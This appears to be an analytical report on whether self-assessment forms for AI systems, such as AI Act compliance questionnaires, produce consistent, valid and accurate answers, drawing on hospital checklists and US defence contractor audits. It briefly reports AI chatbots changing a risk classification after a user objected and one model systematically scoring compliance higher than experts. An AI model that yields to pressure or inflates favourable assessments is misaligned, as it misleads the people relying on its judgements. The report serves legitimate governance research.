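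People also misread questions. When the tool asked about prohibited practices, several participants thought about how someone might misuse their system rather than its intended use. Assessors may also disagree about what they are assessing, because a company must decide whether an AI feature is a separate system or part of a larger one. appliedAI Institute's *The hidden first step of AI Act compliance* links this problem to modular software, frequent updates and components from other suppliers. If one assessor answers for a recruitment platform's ranking feature and another for the whole platform, their forms might conflict even if both are accurate.

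Definitions and worked examples help with vague terms, and participants in *Self-Service or Not?* consulted them more than any other form of help. Anchored answers go further by describing what each answer requires. For example, Huang and colleagues score the control on excessive requests to a model 0 for no limit, 1 for a static limit, 2 for a separate limit for each customer, and 3 for a limit that adapts to circumstances. Choosing among these leaves an assessor less freedom than deciding whether protection is "adequate". Huang and colleagues also list the files that count as evidence for each control, so that a missing file leads to a low score rather than a guess.

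A second assessor can catch problems that anchors don't prevent, provided both assessors answer before they confer. After scoring, Huang and colleagues' assessors together re-examined the evidence wherever they disagreed, and kept the lower score if it was still ambiguous. This rule, a form of adjudication, lowers a developer's score when its evidence is poor. It also produces a single answer that looks more certain than it is, so the developer should keep both original answers.

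Another option is to average several assessors' scores. *Radiomics for differentiating radiation-induced brain injury from recurrence in gliomas*, a review of brain-scan studies, reported an ICC for one scored form of 0.628 for a single reader and 0.835 for the average of three. Averaging works well against random errors, but if assessors hold different standards, as the psychiatrists did, the average may reflect a standard that none of them would defend.

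Evidence that added guidance makes assessors agree more is mixed. Hanif and colleagues' decision tree raised alpha from 0.32 to 0.44 on the obvious cases but lowered it from 0.23 to 0.09 on the difficult ones, perhaps because more questions gave people more chances to disagree. *Reproducibility of methodological radiomics score (METRICS)* reports an ICC of 0.393 among raters without training and 0.433 among raters with it, with heavily overlapping margins of error. A form's designer therefore can't assume that added guidance has worked, and should test it by having several people complete the form for the same system.

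### When a small disagreement changes the result

When a form turns a score into a category, two assessors can agree on almost every question and still reach different results. The fictional Canadian department scored less than a point above the mitigation threshold, so a colleague who deducted one point for an incomplete audit trail would put the project at Level III instead of Level II.

The two security assessors' scores show how easily this could happen. The 15 scores for KServe would total 16 out of 45 for one assessor and 19 for the other. With a pass mark of 18, the project would fail under the first assessor and pass under the second. For vLLM, both totals would be 12, so a reader who saw only the totals would think the assessors fully agreed, although they disagreed on four of the 15 controls.

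The gap for KServe is nearly 7 percentage points. Canada's form has four levels, each about 25 points wide. If two assessors of a Canadian project typically differed by that much, and scores were spread evenly over the scale, they would assign different levels to about one project in five. Both assumptions are rough, but a department can easily check whether its score is close to a boundary between levels. If it is, the department should get a second assessment before relying on the level.

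Forms that don't add up points can be even more sensitive. Huang and colleagues' framework rates how feasible each known type of attack is, and if any core defence scores 0, the attack gets the worst rating whatever the other scores are. They argue that disagreement is unlikely to affect the results much, since nearly all of it was by a single level. That seems too reassuring. In 7 of the 12 disagreements, one assessor gave a 0 and the other did not, so they differed over whether the control existed at all. One of the disputed controls, in both projects, was the publication of checksums that let users verify a release, which the framework treats as a natural core defence against supply-chain attacks. (Neither project had a published inventory of its software components, another natural core defence, so some attacks would have received the worst rating anyway.)

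### Agreement on a wrong answer

Language models can fill in forms quickly, so repeating an assessment takes little time. No 2026 study appears to have measured how consistently they complete an AI impact assessment, but several have tested related tasks. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) tested a model on sorting described systems into the Act's risk classes, and compared its answers with an answer key rather than with other assessors' answers. The model found 88% of the high-risk systems, and 82% of the systems it labelled high-risk were high-risk.

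Marino and colleagues had earlier compared ten models' scores with the median score of their legal experts. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.624 to 0.863, so the best models came close to the experts' collective judgement. But some models tended to give higher compliance scores than the experts did. OpenAI's o3 mini scored higher on 54.2% of the excerpts and lower on only 1.7%. A developer who ran that model repeatedly might get the same score each time, but one higher than the experts would give.

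Two studies found that models' answers agreed more with one another than with people's. In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026), four models completed a form that documents a type of computer simulation. Across 44 questions, the average similarity in meaning was 0.586 between the models' answers and 0.497 between the models' answers and a person's. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026), models answered security surveys in place of human experts. Their answers barely changed from run to run but differed substantially from the experts'. People can be wrong too, so neither result proves that the models were wrong. But consistent answers from similar models are weak evidence that the answers are right.

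The same is true of people who share the same employer and training. The four raters who sorted the AI Act's requirements all worked in AI at one institution, and *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* acknowledges that their agreement shows consistency, not correctness. At the hiring-software company, the engineer and the compliance officer might both tick "we tested for bias" because they remember the same meeting, where a colleague promised to run the test. They would agree even if the colleague never ran it.

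## Construct validity: whether the answers measure safety or compliance

Suppose the colleague did run the bias test, so the tick beside "we tested for bias" is true. A customer who reads it wants to know whether the software treats applicants fairly and is safe to use. Concluding that from the tick requires four inferences, each of which can fail even if everyone at the company is honest.

### From a tick to a safe system

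The customer first infers that the company did the testing. This assumes that both mean the same thing by "tested". An engineer might tick "yes" because the team tried a dozen CVs by hand, because the supplier of the underlying model ran some tests, or because a colleague tested last year's version.

The customer then infers that the testing was adequate, which assumes it covered the right people in the right way. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) points out that bias tests limited to two genders leave out non-binary people, and that aggregated results can hide harm to people who belong to two disadvantaged groups. Suppose the company tests its software on 400 equally qualified applicants and gets these fictional selection figures.

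| | Under 45 | 45 and over | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Men** | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 60 of 200 |
| **Women** | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 60 of 200 |
| **Everyone** | 60 of 200 | 60 of 200 | 120 of 400 |

The software selects older women half as often as older men. A company that compared the sexes and the age groups separately would miss this, because the software selects 30% of men, 30% of women and 30% of each age group.

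A company can truthfully say "we tested for bias" even if its test found serious bias, because the question is about whether the company tested, not what it found. A customer who infers from adequate testing that the software is fair may therefore be wrong. Even a good result shows fairness only if the company chose a suitable criterion. *Measuring What Matters: Connecting AI Ethics Evaluations to System Attributes, Hazards, and Harms* (2025) traced 791 measures from a criterion, such as equal rates of favourable predictions across groups, to a property of the system, then to a hazard, and then to a harm, such as the denial of a loan. The hiring software could meet the equal-rates criterion and still pick the weaker candidates among the women and the stronger ones among the men.

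Finally, the customer infers that fair software is safe. But fair software could still leak applicants' medical details, or rank everyone equally badly while recruiters stop reading the CVs themselves. An answer about bias is therefore not enough to support this inference.

The tick helps only with the first inference. To judge whether the testing was adequate and learn what it found, the customer needs the test report.

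### What the questions leave out

A form with many questions might fill some of these gaps, if the questions cover what matters. Tao and colleagues checked this for twelve online tools advertised as helping companies comply with the AI Act: eight questionnaires, two chatbots and two programs that analyse technical material such as model documentation. They wrote six scenarios, including a CV screener, a spam filter and a system that reads employees' emotions at work, and entered each into the eight questionnaires, which produced 48 reports. They also recorded which of 18 articles of the Act each of the twelve tools covered.

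| Subject in the AI Act | All tools (of 12) | Questionnaires only (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a system is high-risk | 10 | 8 |
| Risk management | 5 | 1 |
| Data governance | 5 | 1 |
| Record-keeping, including logs | 4 | 1 |
| Human oversight | 5 | 1 |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 4 | 0 |

The questionnaires cover the classification of systems well but barely address the duties that follow from it. One question can establish that a product ranks job applicants, but establishing that its training data are good enough requires records and someone competent to read them. Many of the tools stop at about the point where those are needed. This is not a flaw in a tool that promises only to classify a system, but Tao and colleagues advise against treating its report as evidence of compliance.

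Some questions also produce a wrong result from a true answer. One questionnaire listed "real-time biometric identification" among the prohibited practices, without limiting it to law enforcement in public places. A private company that truthfully selected it would be told, wrongly, that its system was prohibited. To continue, the company had to falsely select "none of the practices mentioned". None of the twelve tools visibly checked whether a user's answers were complete or consistent.

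The chatbots had a different weakness. One wrongly classified a system as prohibited when it ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o model, but correctly classified the same system as high-risk when it ran on GPT-5. In another conversation, a chatbot changed its answer from "prohibited" to "high-risk" after the user objected. The new answer was correct, but a user with a product to sell could also object to a correct answer in the hope of changing it. These single examples don't show how often such changes happen, but a customer who receives only the final answer can't tell which model produced it or how many objections came before it.

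Johnson and Heidari's classroom study shows similar gaps in forms that governments and companies have used. Student teams used the forms to assess a video chatbot, half of them for general use and half for conducting first job interviews. A student who used Canada's form noted afterwards that no question made the team consider accessibility or which groups the system might harm most. Canada later added questions about accessibility. A student who used Microsoft's form thought it covered little beyond privacy and discrimination.

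Students also had trouble with the existing questions. Some said terms such as "reliability" lacked clear definitions, or that a yes-or-no choice hid important differences. Several could not interpret Canada's scores. Teams with the general-purpose chatbot struggled with questions that assumed a single known use. This matters because many developers now sell models that customers adapt to their own purposes.

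The most serious complaint concerned the mitigation questions on Canada's form. One student noticed that many of them gave credit for having a procedure, even an in-house one, without specifying what it should contain. A department could therefore earn points for a worthless procedure, which the score would count as adequate mitigation.

The students had only a paragraph about each product, so a real team would find some questions easier. That doesn't weaken the complaint about in-house procedures, which concerns the wording of the form.

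### Adding up the points

Even a form with all the right questions can combine the answers badly. Suppose a customer scores two hiring-software companies from 0 to 3 on five items and requires 12 points out of 15.

| Item | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Data records | 3 | 2 |
| Technical documentation | 3 | 2 |
| Staff training | 3 | 2 |
| Incident plan | 3 | 2 |
| Bias testing | 0 | 3 |
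| **Total** | **12** | **11** |

Company A passes without testing for bias, while Company B fails despite doing the most thorough testing. Adding up points makes sense only if strength on one item makes up for weakness on another. That is reasonable in a spelling test, where a pupil who misses one word and gets another right has shown about the same ability as a pupil who does the reverse. But an excellent staff training course doesn't protect an applicant whom untested software rejects because of her age.

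Weighting the items helps somewhat. If bias testing counted double, Company B would lead by 14 points to 12. On a form with fifty items, though, double weight would hardly matter. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an outside rating of AI companies' published safety frameworks, gives monitoring for novel risks a weight of 10% within its part of the rating, so a company that scores zero on it, as at least one did, loses at most a tenth of the marks for that part. Canada's form has a similar weakness, since a department could score nothing for consultation and still earn the full deduction for mitigation.

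A form's designer can instead fail any company that scores zero on an essential item, much as Huang and colleagues' security framework does, but the result then depends more on who does the scoring. If the designer publishes the item scores beside the total, as the frontier framework rating does, readers can at least see the zeros.

### Whether high scorers have fewer failures

A self-assessment can have sensible questions and scoring and still fail to identify the safer systems. The direct test is whether systems with higher scores go on to have fewer failures. Nobody appears to have published such a test for an AI self-assessment.

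Most of these instruments come with no evidence that their designers tested them. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviews 226 tools for responsible AI, including checklists, documentation templates and software. Only 82 (36.3%) came with any evidence that their creators had checked whether they were usable or effective, even though a hypothetical case study was enough to count. Kuehnert and colleagues warn that unvalidated tools may create "a false sense of assurance".

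McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) surveyed about 500 organisations and found that the average score for responsible AI maturity rose from 2.0 to 2.3 in a year, while the share reporting AI incidents stayed at roughly 8%. It doesn't report whether the organisations with high scores were the ones that avoided incidents. The stable share of organisations reporting incidents might be an improvement, since the use of AI was growing, or more mature organisations might notice more of their own failures.

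The consultancy EY reports that companies with measures such as real-time monitoring and oversight committees see far fewer risks, but the companies themselves reported both the measures and the risks. Nearly every company in EY's survey said it had lost money through AI-related incidents, while only 8% in McKinsey's survey reported any incident, so the two surveys almost certainly counted different things.

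A better study would take failures from an independent record, such as the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) found 1,123 incidents in the database from 2020 to 2026 that bore on how organisations govern AI after release, and analysed 480 of them. The paper describes these as publicly visible failures, not a complete count. If hiring software wrongly rejects applicants and nobody notices, the failure might never appear in the database. A researcher would also need the developers' self-assessments, which most developers keep private.

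#### The evidence from hospitals

American hospitals offer the nearest real test of whether such answers measure safety. The Leapfrog Group, a non-profit that grew out of large employers' efforts to buy safer health care, runs a voluntary survey in which hospitals report which safety practices they have adopted. The public sees the results, as with some AI self-assessments, but other bodies separately record what happens to patients.

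R. Adams Dudley and his colleagues divided 155 hospitals into four groups by their scores in the 2006 survey. The Massachusetts Nurses Association (2009) reported that 1.97%, 2.04%, 1.96% and 2.00% of patients died in hospital, from the lowest-scoring group to the highest. Scores on a shorter version, with 13 practices, were no more closely related to death rates. Hospital administrators had complained that the questions were too cumbersome and too vague.

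Studies of particular patient groups gave similar results. *Association Between Leapfrog Safe Practices Score and Hospital Mortality in Major Surgery* (Qian, Lustik and colleagues, 2011) examined more than 46,000 heart, aorta and hip operations. After adjustment for differences between patients and hospitals, the odds ratio between the safety score and death was 1.000, where 1 means no association (95% confidence interval 0.999 to 1.001).

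That interval probably describes the effect of one point on a scale with hundreds of points. If so, a difference of 100 points could still correspond to odds of death about 10% lower or higher. The study therefore rules out a large effect but not a modest one.

Glance, Dick and Osler (2011), in *Relationship between Leapfrog Safe Practices Survey and outcomes in trauma*, found that survey scores were essentially unrelated to deaths or hospital infections among injured patients either. Their data covered more than 42,000 patients at 58 trauma centres, according to Fox News. The result for infections matters because some of the practices aim directly at preventing them.

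A later and larger study suggests why the scores predicted so little. The University of Michigan's *Honesty may not be the best policy for hospital safety grades* describes work by Shawna Smith, Jennifer Meddings and colleagues on eight self-reported practices. Most hospitals reported perfect scores on most of them. The scores had little to do with the same hospitals' infection rates, or with whether the government had penalised them for infections and readmissions. (One practice did go with slightly lower odds of a penalty, but with so many comparisons, one such result could easily be chance.)

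Meddings explained that the item on hand hygiene recorded whether a hospital had a hand-washing protocol, "not how often healthcare workers are washing their hands". An AI developer's statement that "we tested for bias" has the same weakness. *Exploring the association between patient satisfaction and hospital quality* found that hospitals with better overall letter grades from Leapfrog tend to have better patient experience, but the grade also includes publicly available data, so this finding does little to validate the self-reported part.

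AI developers probably vary more in how careful they are than hospitals do, because licensing and inspection keep the worst hospitals out. That would make it easier for a form to separate careless developers from careful ones. But medical researchers had studied many of the hospital practices before anyone put them in a survey, and few items on AI forms have that kind of research behind them. A developer who claims that a high score predicts safety therefore has more to prove than the hospitals did.

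### The case for asking about process

Defenders of these forms can reply that good process makes good outcomes more likely, even if no score captures this well. Outcomes are also a seriously flawed measure, because careless organisations are often lucky. Suppose a careful developer has a 1% chance of a serious failure each year and a careless one has 2%. After a year, 99% of careful developers and 98% of careless ones will have clean records, even though the careless ones are twice as dangerous. An outsider would learn far more from how developers work than from these records.

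The reply is right in principle, but only if the process is linked to the outcome. Avedis Donabedian, who founded much of the modern study of health-care quality, distinguished structure (such as staff and equipment), process (what providers do for patients) and outcome. PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, describes his framework as assessing elements of structure or process "with proven connections to key outcomes". He regarded structure as the most indirect and unreliable indicator of quality, according to *Assessing Quality of Care in Pharmacy* (2018). Many items on AI forms concern structure, such as whether the company has a policy or a responsible officer.

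Cybersecurity provides the best evidence that self-reported practices can predict outcomes. The insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared companies' answers to a questionnaire of hundreds of questions with its own records of cyber insurance claims. In a later report, Marsh found that companies that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to suffer a material cyber event.

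The details of a safeguard mattered too. Shapefin reported from the same research that each additional 25% of a company's computers with intrusion-detection software was associated with a further 10% fall in the likelihood of a breach. Among companies that required more than a password to log in, a breach was 9% less likely at those whose logins also resisted phishing, in which attackers trick people into handing over their credentials.

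Marsh McLennan sells advice on these risks, and companies that rehearse for breaches probably take other precautions too, so the figures don't prove that the safeguards caused the difference. But they show that answers on a form can help predict later failures. One likely reason is that the useful questions covered the type and extent of a specific safeguard, and that safeguard acted directly on the failure being counted.

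The hospital evidence is also less consistently negative for specific practices than for total scores. Among 1,860 hospitals that Leapfrog had targeted, 15.2% of heart-attack patients died within 30 days at hospitals with computerised ordering of drugs and tests, compared with 16.7% at hospitals without it. But richer hospitals may both buy such systems and treat heart attacks better. Qian and colleagues also found no link between computerised ordering and deaths after surgery.

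For AI, a question about process deserves weight to the extent that someone has shown that the process reduces the relevant failure. "What share of rejected applicants did a person review last month?" plausibly relates to wrongful rejections, and a researcher could test the connection. "Do you have an AI ethics policy?" is much further from meeting this standard. The hardest cases are disasters such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Because they are rare, process may be nearly all that an outsider can examine, but no one can confirm that the process works.

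### When passing becomes the goal

Any link between a practice and an outcome can weaken once organisations want the score for its own sake. Before a customer requires a bias policy, the companies that have one are probably those that worry about bias. Afterwards every company writes one, because the contract is worth far more than the afternoon it takes to write a policy. The item then no longer separates careful companies from careless ones, even though every answer is true.

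Meddings says measures "top out" when nearly everyone reports a perfect score. This isn't always a failure, since a survey that led every hospital to adopt a useful protocol would have done some good. But patients can no longer use the score to choose between hospitals.

Leapfrog's scoring made the problem worse because it compared each hospital with the average. The average was close to perfect, so a perfect score did little to raise a hospital's grade, while admitting a gap could lower it a great deal. Smith and Meddings simulated the participation of hospitals that had skipped the survey, and found that those with less than perfect practices would often have received a worse grade by reporting them than by not taking part.

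Developers can also tailor their answers to get the result they want. Tao and colleagues warn that users of compliance tools may omit facts, choose ambiguous descriptions, or keep questioning a chatbot until its answer improves. One of Johnson and Heidari's students, confused by Canada's point system, asked for a way to see which other answers would lower the score. The student wanted to understand the form, but a department that wanted fewer duties could use the same feature to choose answers that lower its score.

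### Rules precise enough to check

Self-assessment works better as evidence that a company followed a precise rule. Suppose a rule requires a provider to register its system before selling it. The rule defines what counts as registration, the provider has the date in its records, and anyone with access to the register can settle a dispute. The provider might still answer falsely, but if it did register the system before selling it, it has complied.

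Safety has no such definition. To write one, a developer would have to list the ways its system could cause harm, including ways nobody has thought of, and predict how customers will use it.

Much of what people call compliance is closer to safety, in that a provider can't confirm it by checking its records. For example, the AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. When legal experts in Marino and colleagues' study rated whether one system's risk management complied, their ratings ranged from one end of the scale to the other. A provider's self-assessment can therefore be good evidence on registration but poor evidence on risk management, and a single declaration that the system "complies with the Act" covers both.

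Regulators could respond by making more of their rules precise, but a precise rule is often less directly connected to the harm it is meant to prevent. For example, a company can easily assess whether it follows a rule to keep its logs for six months, but it can follow that rule without anyone opening the logs.

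## Accuracy: what independent checks of self-reported answers have found

The tick beside "we tested for bias" may be true but uninformative, or it may be false because the colleague at the hiring-software company never ran the promised test. The second case would be a false yes, a favourable answer given when the condition asked about is not met. Accuracy is the degree to which self-reported answers agree with what an independent check finds, so finding out how often people give false yeses requires such checks.

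The most useful comparisons come from operating theatres, US defence contracting and machine-learning conferences. In each, people answered set questions about their own work, and someone else then checked the work. None of them was filling in an AI impact assessment, so the results apply to AI developers to varying degrees.

### Surgical teams

In 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced a surgical safety checklist. The team is supposed to pause before the anaesthetic ("sign-in"), before the first cut ("time-out") and before the patient leaves the room ("sign-out"), and go through points such as the patient's identity and the planned operation aloud. Somebody ticks off the items on paper or on a screen. The completed checklist is a self-assessment of that operation, and an observer in the room can see whether it is true.

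In a regional network of nine Spanish hospitals, researchers watched 85 operations and compared the checks they saw with those the staff recorded. Agreement was barely better than chance on every item (kappa below 0.13), and the records showed significantly more checks than the teams had carried out. Even so, staff had fully completed the form in only 28.4% of a separate sample of 280 operations from the same hospitals. Electronic forms were associated with better records but worse practice, perhaps because they make it easier to tick the boxes but not to do the checks.

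In *Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading!*, Brown, Bermingham and Vermeulen (2021) report a similar problem at a hospital in Adelaide, Australia, where staff records differed significantly from what observers saw. They warn that a hospital that relies only on paper records may miss serious safety problems. The Adelaide hospital raised its use of the checklist from 3.5% to 63% through five rounds of changes to the process, but the starting figure comes from one hospital and is no guide to hospitals in general.

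British hospitals' own audits showed high compliance, but direct observation found that checks were often skipped or left incomplete. *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist* (2013) reports on 294 operations that researchers watched in five hospitals. Teams attempted the time-out in 87.4% of operations and the sign-out in 8.8%. When they attempted a time-out, they communicated all the required information 54.9% of the time. A record that a time-out took place would therefore usually have been right, but a record that the team had covered everything would have been wrong in about half of all operations. The observers didn't compare their notes with the record of each operation, so the study can't show exactly how often staff recorded checks they hadn't done. Attempts at the time-out ranged from 42% of operations in one hospital to 100% in another.

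#### Forty-five operations on video

Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, compared video recordings of 45 operations in one Copenhagen theatre with the electronic records, where a nurse had ticked off the checklist items. On average, the records showed 89% of the 28 items as complete, while the video showed 47%. The results were much better for some items than for others.

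| Item | Operations where the video shows it | Operations where the record shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's identity (time-out) | 45 | 45 |
| Patient's identity (sign-in) | 45 | 39 |
| Risk of inhaling stomach contents (sign-in) | 30 | 31 |
| Site of the operation (time-out) | 34 | 45 |
| Anaesthetist's concerns (time-out) | 10 | 40 |
| Introduction of the team (time-out) | 3 | 43 |
| Check of the blood-oxygen monitor (sign-in) | 1 | 36 |
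| Sterile surgical field (time-out) | 0 | 40 |

At the time-out, the records were entirely accurate about whether the team had confirmed the patient's identity. At sign-in, they understated the team's checks, because the nurse left the item unticked in six operations even though the team confirmed the identity every time.

In the row on inhaling stomach contents, the totals are close but the individual records are often wrong. Møller and colleagues found that the record matched the video of the same operation in only 26 of 45 cases (58%). The other 19 must be ten checks recorded but not done and nine done but not recorded, which nearly cancel out in the totals. A hospital manager who read only the totals would have been well informed, but anyone relying on the record of one particular operation would have done little better than chance. AI developers' self-assessments could have the same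 problem. A regulator might learn from a thousand of them roughly how many developers test for bias, while a customer with one of those forms learns very little about one product.

By contrast, all 40 errors on team introductions were false yeses, in which the nurse recorded an introduction that had not happened.

Part of the overall gap depends on what counts as done. Møller and colleagues counted an item only if somebody said it aloud during the right pause. The staff checked the blood-oxygen monitor and the anaesthesia machine silently. They counted the sponges and instruments aloud in every operation, but often too early for the count to belong to the sign-out. A nurse who ticked these items was right that the work had been done, even though the team hadn't done it as the checklist requires. The strict definition doesn't explain the gap for introductions, which can only be done aloud,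 or for the sign-out as a whole, which appears in 42 records but only 36 videos, so at least six recorded sign-outs never happened.

Habit probably also played a part. In 31 operations the nurse ticked almost everything at sign-in, while in the other 14 the nurse left most of the anaesthesia team's items blank. This seems to reflect different ways of filling in the form more than differences between the operations.

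The study covers one operating theatre and mostly planned, daytime surgery. Staff may have completed some sign-in checks before the patient entered the room. They also knew about the cameras, which if anything should have improved their behaviour.

#### The dispute over Ontario

Inaccurate self-reports can make it impossible to tell whether a safety practice works. In 2010 Ontario began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used the surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 procedures at 101 hospitals before and after each hospital adopted the checklist. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. An international study in 2009 had found that the death rate nearly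 halved, from 1.5% to 0.8%, after the checklist was introduced.

Ontario's hospitals reported at least 98% compliance with the surgical safety checklist from mid-2010 onwards. Urbach and colleagues' study shows that the checklist does little in ordinary hospitals only if those reports were accurate. Otherwise, the study measured the effect of ordering hospitals to use a checklist rather than the effect of using one.

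The surgeon Atul Gawande, whose team helped develop the checklist, took the second view. In *When checklists work and when they don’t*, he compared the study to a drug trial in which nobody knows whether the patients took the drug, and wrote that self-reported compliance "does not remotely correlate with reality". The Spanish figures nearly support that claim, but the Danish figures show that it is too sweeping, since some items were right every time. *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* (The Hospitalist, 2014) excerpted an editorial in which Lucian Leape of Harvard raised a similar doubt.

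Gawande also objected that the study was too small to detect a real fall in deaths. Urbach and colleagues had already argued that a sample of this size would have revealed an effect as large as earlier studies found. Both points are correct, because the confidence interval for the odds ratio for death ran from 0.80 to 1.03, where 1 means no change. This excludes a halving of the odds but narrowly includes the 18% reduction that Gawande cites from a programme in 74 American veterans' hospitals, where staff first had a day of team training.

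The two sides were closer on the self-reports than their dispute suggests. Urbach and colleagues conceded that poor adherence might explain their result. Urbach then co-wrote *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (2014) with Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues. They interviewed 51 nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists and concluded that staff often documented the checklist as complete when it was not. But interviews can't establish how often this happened, and without observers in Ontario's operating theatres, nobody can say what share of the reported 98% adherence was real.

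AI policy could face the same problem. Suppose a government requires developers to test for bias, and nearly all of them report that they do, but complaints about unfair software don't fall. The government would not know whether to replace the test or check which developers were actually running it.

Error rates on surgical checklists are a poor guide to how accurately AI developers fill in self-assessments. A nurse ticks 28 boxes for each patient while looking after them. A developer fills in a form at a desk, with time to look up the logs, and should make fewer careless mistakes. But the nurse was in the room, whereas a compliance officer at an AI company may be vouching for work that another department did months earlier. The nurse is in a similar position when ticking the boxes for the anaesthetist's checks.

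### US defence contractors

Defence contracting resembles AI self-assessment more closely, because a company judges its own systems and a customer relies on the result. The US Department of Defense (DoD) requires contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information to meet 110 security requirements written by NIST. The *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology* (2020) sets out how contractors score themselves.

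A contractor starts with 110 points and loses 5, 3 or 1 for each requirement it doesn't meet. It loses 5 for a gap that could let an attacker exploit the network or steal data on a large scale, such as failing to restrict access to authorised users. It loses 3 for a gap with a confined effect, such as leaving sensitive files unencrypted on mobile devices, and 1 for a gap with a limited or indirect effect, such as reissuing old user names too soon. The possible deductions add up to 313, so the lowest possible score is −203.

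The rules are stricter than those of most AI self-assessment forms. With two exceptions, a contractor gets no credit for a partly finished safeguard or for a plan to finish it. But contractors still have to use judgement. A requirement with a "temporary deficiency" counts as met if the contractor has a suitable plan to fix it, and the method doesn't limit how long "temporary" may last, so two honest companies with the same stalled project could score it differently.

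The department also states how much confidence it has in each score. It has "Low" confidence in a contractor's self-assessment "because it is a self-generated score", so even a scrupulous company gets that rating. For "Medium" confidence, trained DoD staff read the company's security plan and look for descriptions that don't address the requirement. For "High" confidence, they examine the safeguards, using evidence such as recent scan results or a demonstration of how employees log in. A "High" assessment begins with the contractor's own score, so it yields two scores for the same company. Comparing these scores across a random selection of contractors would provide nearly ideal evidence of how accurate self-assessments are.

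#### What the auditors found

In 2018 the Secretary of Defense asked for an audit of how well contractors were protecting controlled unclassified information. The DoD Office of Inspector General published the results in *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2019). Its auditors picked 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million, then dropped 17, mostly because those companies kept no relevant information on their own systems or their contract had expired. They assessed the remaining nine and went back to a tenth whose weaknesses they had already reported.

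The auditors reported security weaknesses at all ten. At least seven did not consistently use multifactor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in. Seven allowed weak passwords, and six were slow to fix known vulnerabilities.

This is weaker evidence about accuracy than it looks. The auditors compared the contractors' systems with the rules, not with the contractors' self-assessments. The rules also allowed gaps if a contractor had a plan to close them, so a gap doesn't prove that a contractor answered falsely. And the auditors checked only nine companies, which they didn't choose at random, so the results can't represent all 12,075.

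The audit is better evidence of how officials treated self-assessments. A lawyer for one Navy command believed that a contractor's self-certification was sufficient oversight. An official at the Missile Defense Agency believed that two contractors were fully compliant because they had written security plans. At one of them, the auditors found that only 18 of more than 200 assets on the network were set up to produce activity reports. The auditors pointed out that nobody can judge from a plan whether the safeguards exist and work. That also casts some doubt on the "Medium" rating that the department later gave to reviews of the same kind of plan.

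Few of the contractors' explanations involved a misunderstanding. One company's administrator said that multifactor authentication was a financial hardship for a small business. Another company thought it unnecessary because the building was secure. A third relied on its staff to encrypt portable drives because new drives would be expensive. These contractors knew what they had and hadn't done but had decided it was good enough, and someone who believes that may answer "yes" without feeling dishonest.

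The outside check was also open to dispute. The auditors wanted idle computers to lock after 15 minutes, but the NIST requirement specifies only "a period of inactivity", and the department's own technology office rejected the recommendation. Companies and their auditors sometimes disagree about what a rule should say.

#### A score of 104 and a score of −142

MORSECORP, a contractor in Cambridge, Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 out of a possible 110 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant told the company its real score was −142. The company corrected the figure in June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*.

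No unmet requirement lowers the score by more than five points, so the two assessments must differ on at least 50 of the 110 requirements. Some of the difference might reflect changes in the 18 months between them, though the company admitted that it had not fully implemented the requirements at any time from January 2018 to February 2023. A badly confused assessor could perhaps have produced the original 104, but confusion can't explain why that score stayed in the department's database for eleven months after the consultant's warning.

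The case shows that a self-assessed score can be almost as wrong as the scale allows, and that the customer may not notice for years. The case is not evidence of how often this happens, because the government investigated the company after a lawsuit by a whistleblower who already had reason to think its answers were false.

#### Contractors' confidence in their own scores

Merrill Research surveys contractors every year, asking for their latest score and whether they trust it. The 2026 survey covered 302 contractors, and MeriTalk (2026) reports the results alongside those of earlier years.

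| Year | Average score | Extremely or very confident that their score is accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | −12 | 94% |
| 2025 | 33 | 89% |
| 2026 | 51 | 65% |

CyberSheath, which commissioned the survey, sells compliance services to contractors and benefits from doubts about self-assessment. A third of the respondents hadn't submitted a score. The results also don't show that the scores became less accurate. Fewer contractors than before said the requirements were very hard to understand, and people who understand a rule better may notice assumptions they made in their earlier answers.

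In 2024, the average contractor gave itself a score more than 120 points below full marks, and nearly every contractor was confident in its score. Companies have little reason to invent bad scores, so these self-assessments were probably more accurate, at least broadly, than the flattering ones that followed. Optimistic contractors may still have scored themselves too high.

Among contractors that had undergone a third-party assessment, 63% said they passed at the first attempt, which is mildly encouraging. But that figure is self-reported, nearly all of those companies had paid for help preparing, and companies that expected to fail had good reason to wait. Washington Technology's *CMMC's paradox* (2026) reports that the department paused third-party assessments in July 2026, so outside checks may become scarcer for a while.

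Many defence contractors are small manufacturers with no security specialist on staff. A leading AI company has plenty of experts and should misread fewer technical questions. But the defence requirements are far more precise than most questions on AI forms. If companies can be wrong about whether every workstation needs a second login step, they will surely find it harder to judge whether their training data are "sufficiently representative".

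### Authors of machine-learning papers

The people in the third case are the most like AI developers, and many of them are AI developers. In 2019 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, asked authors to complete a checklist about whether others could reproduce their results, including whether they had provided their code. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) reports that about 40% of authors said they had. At least one reviewer found the code for 71.5% of those papers.

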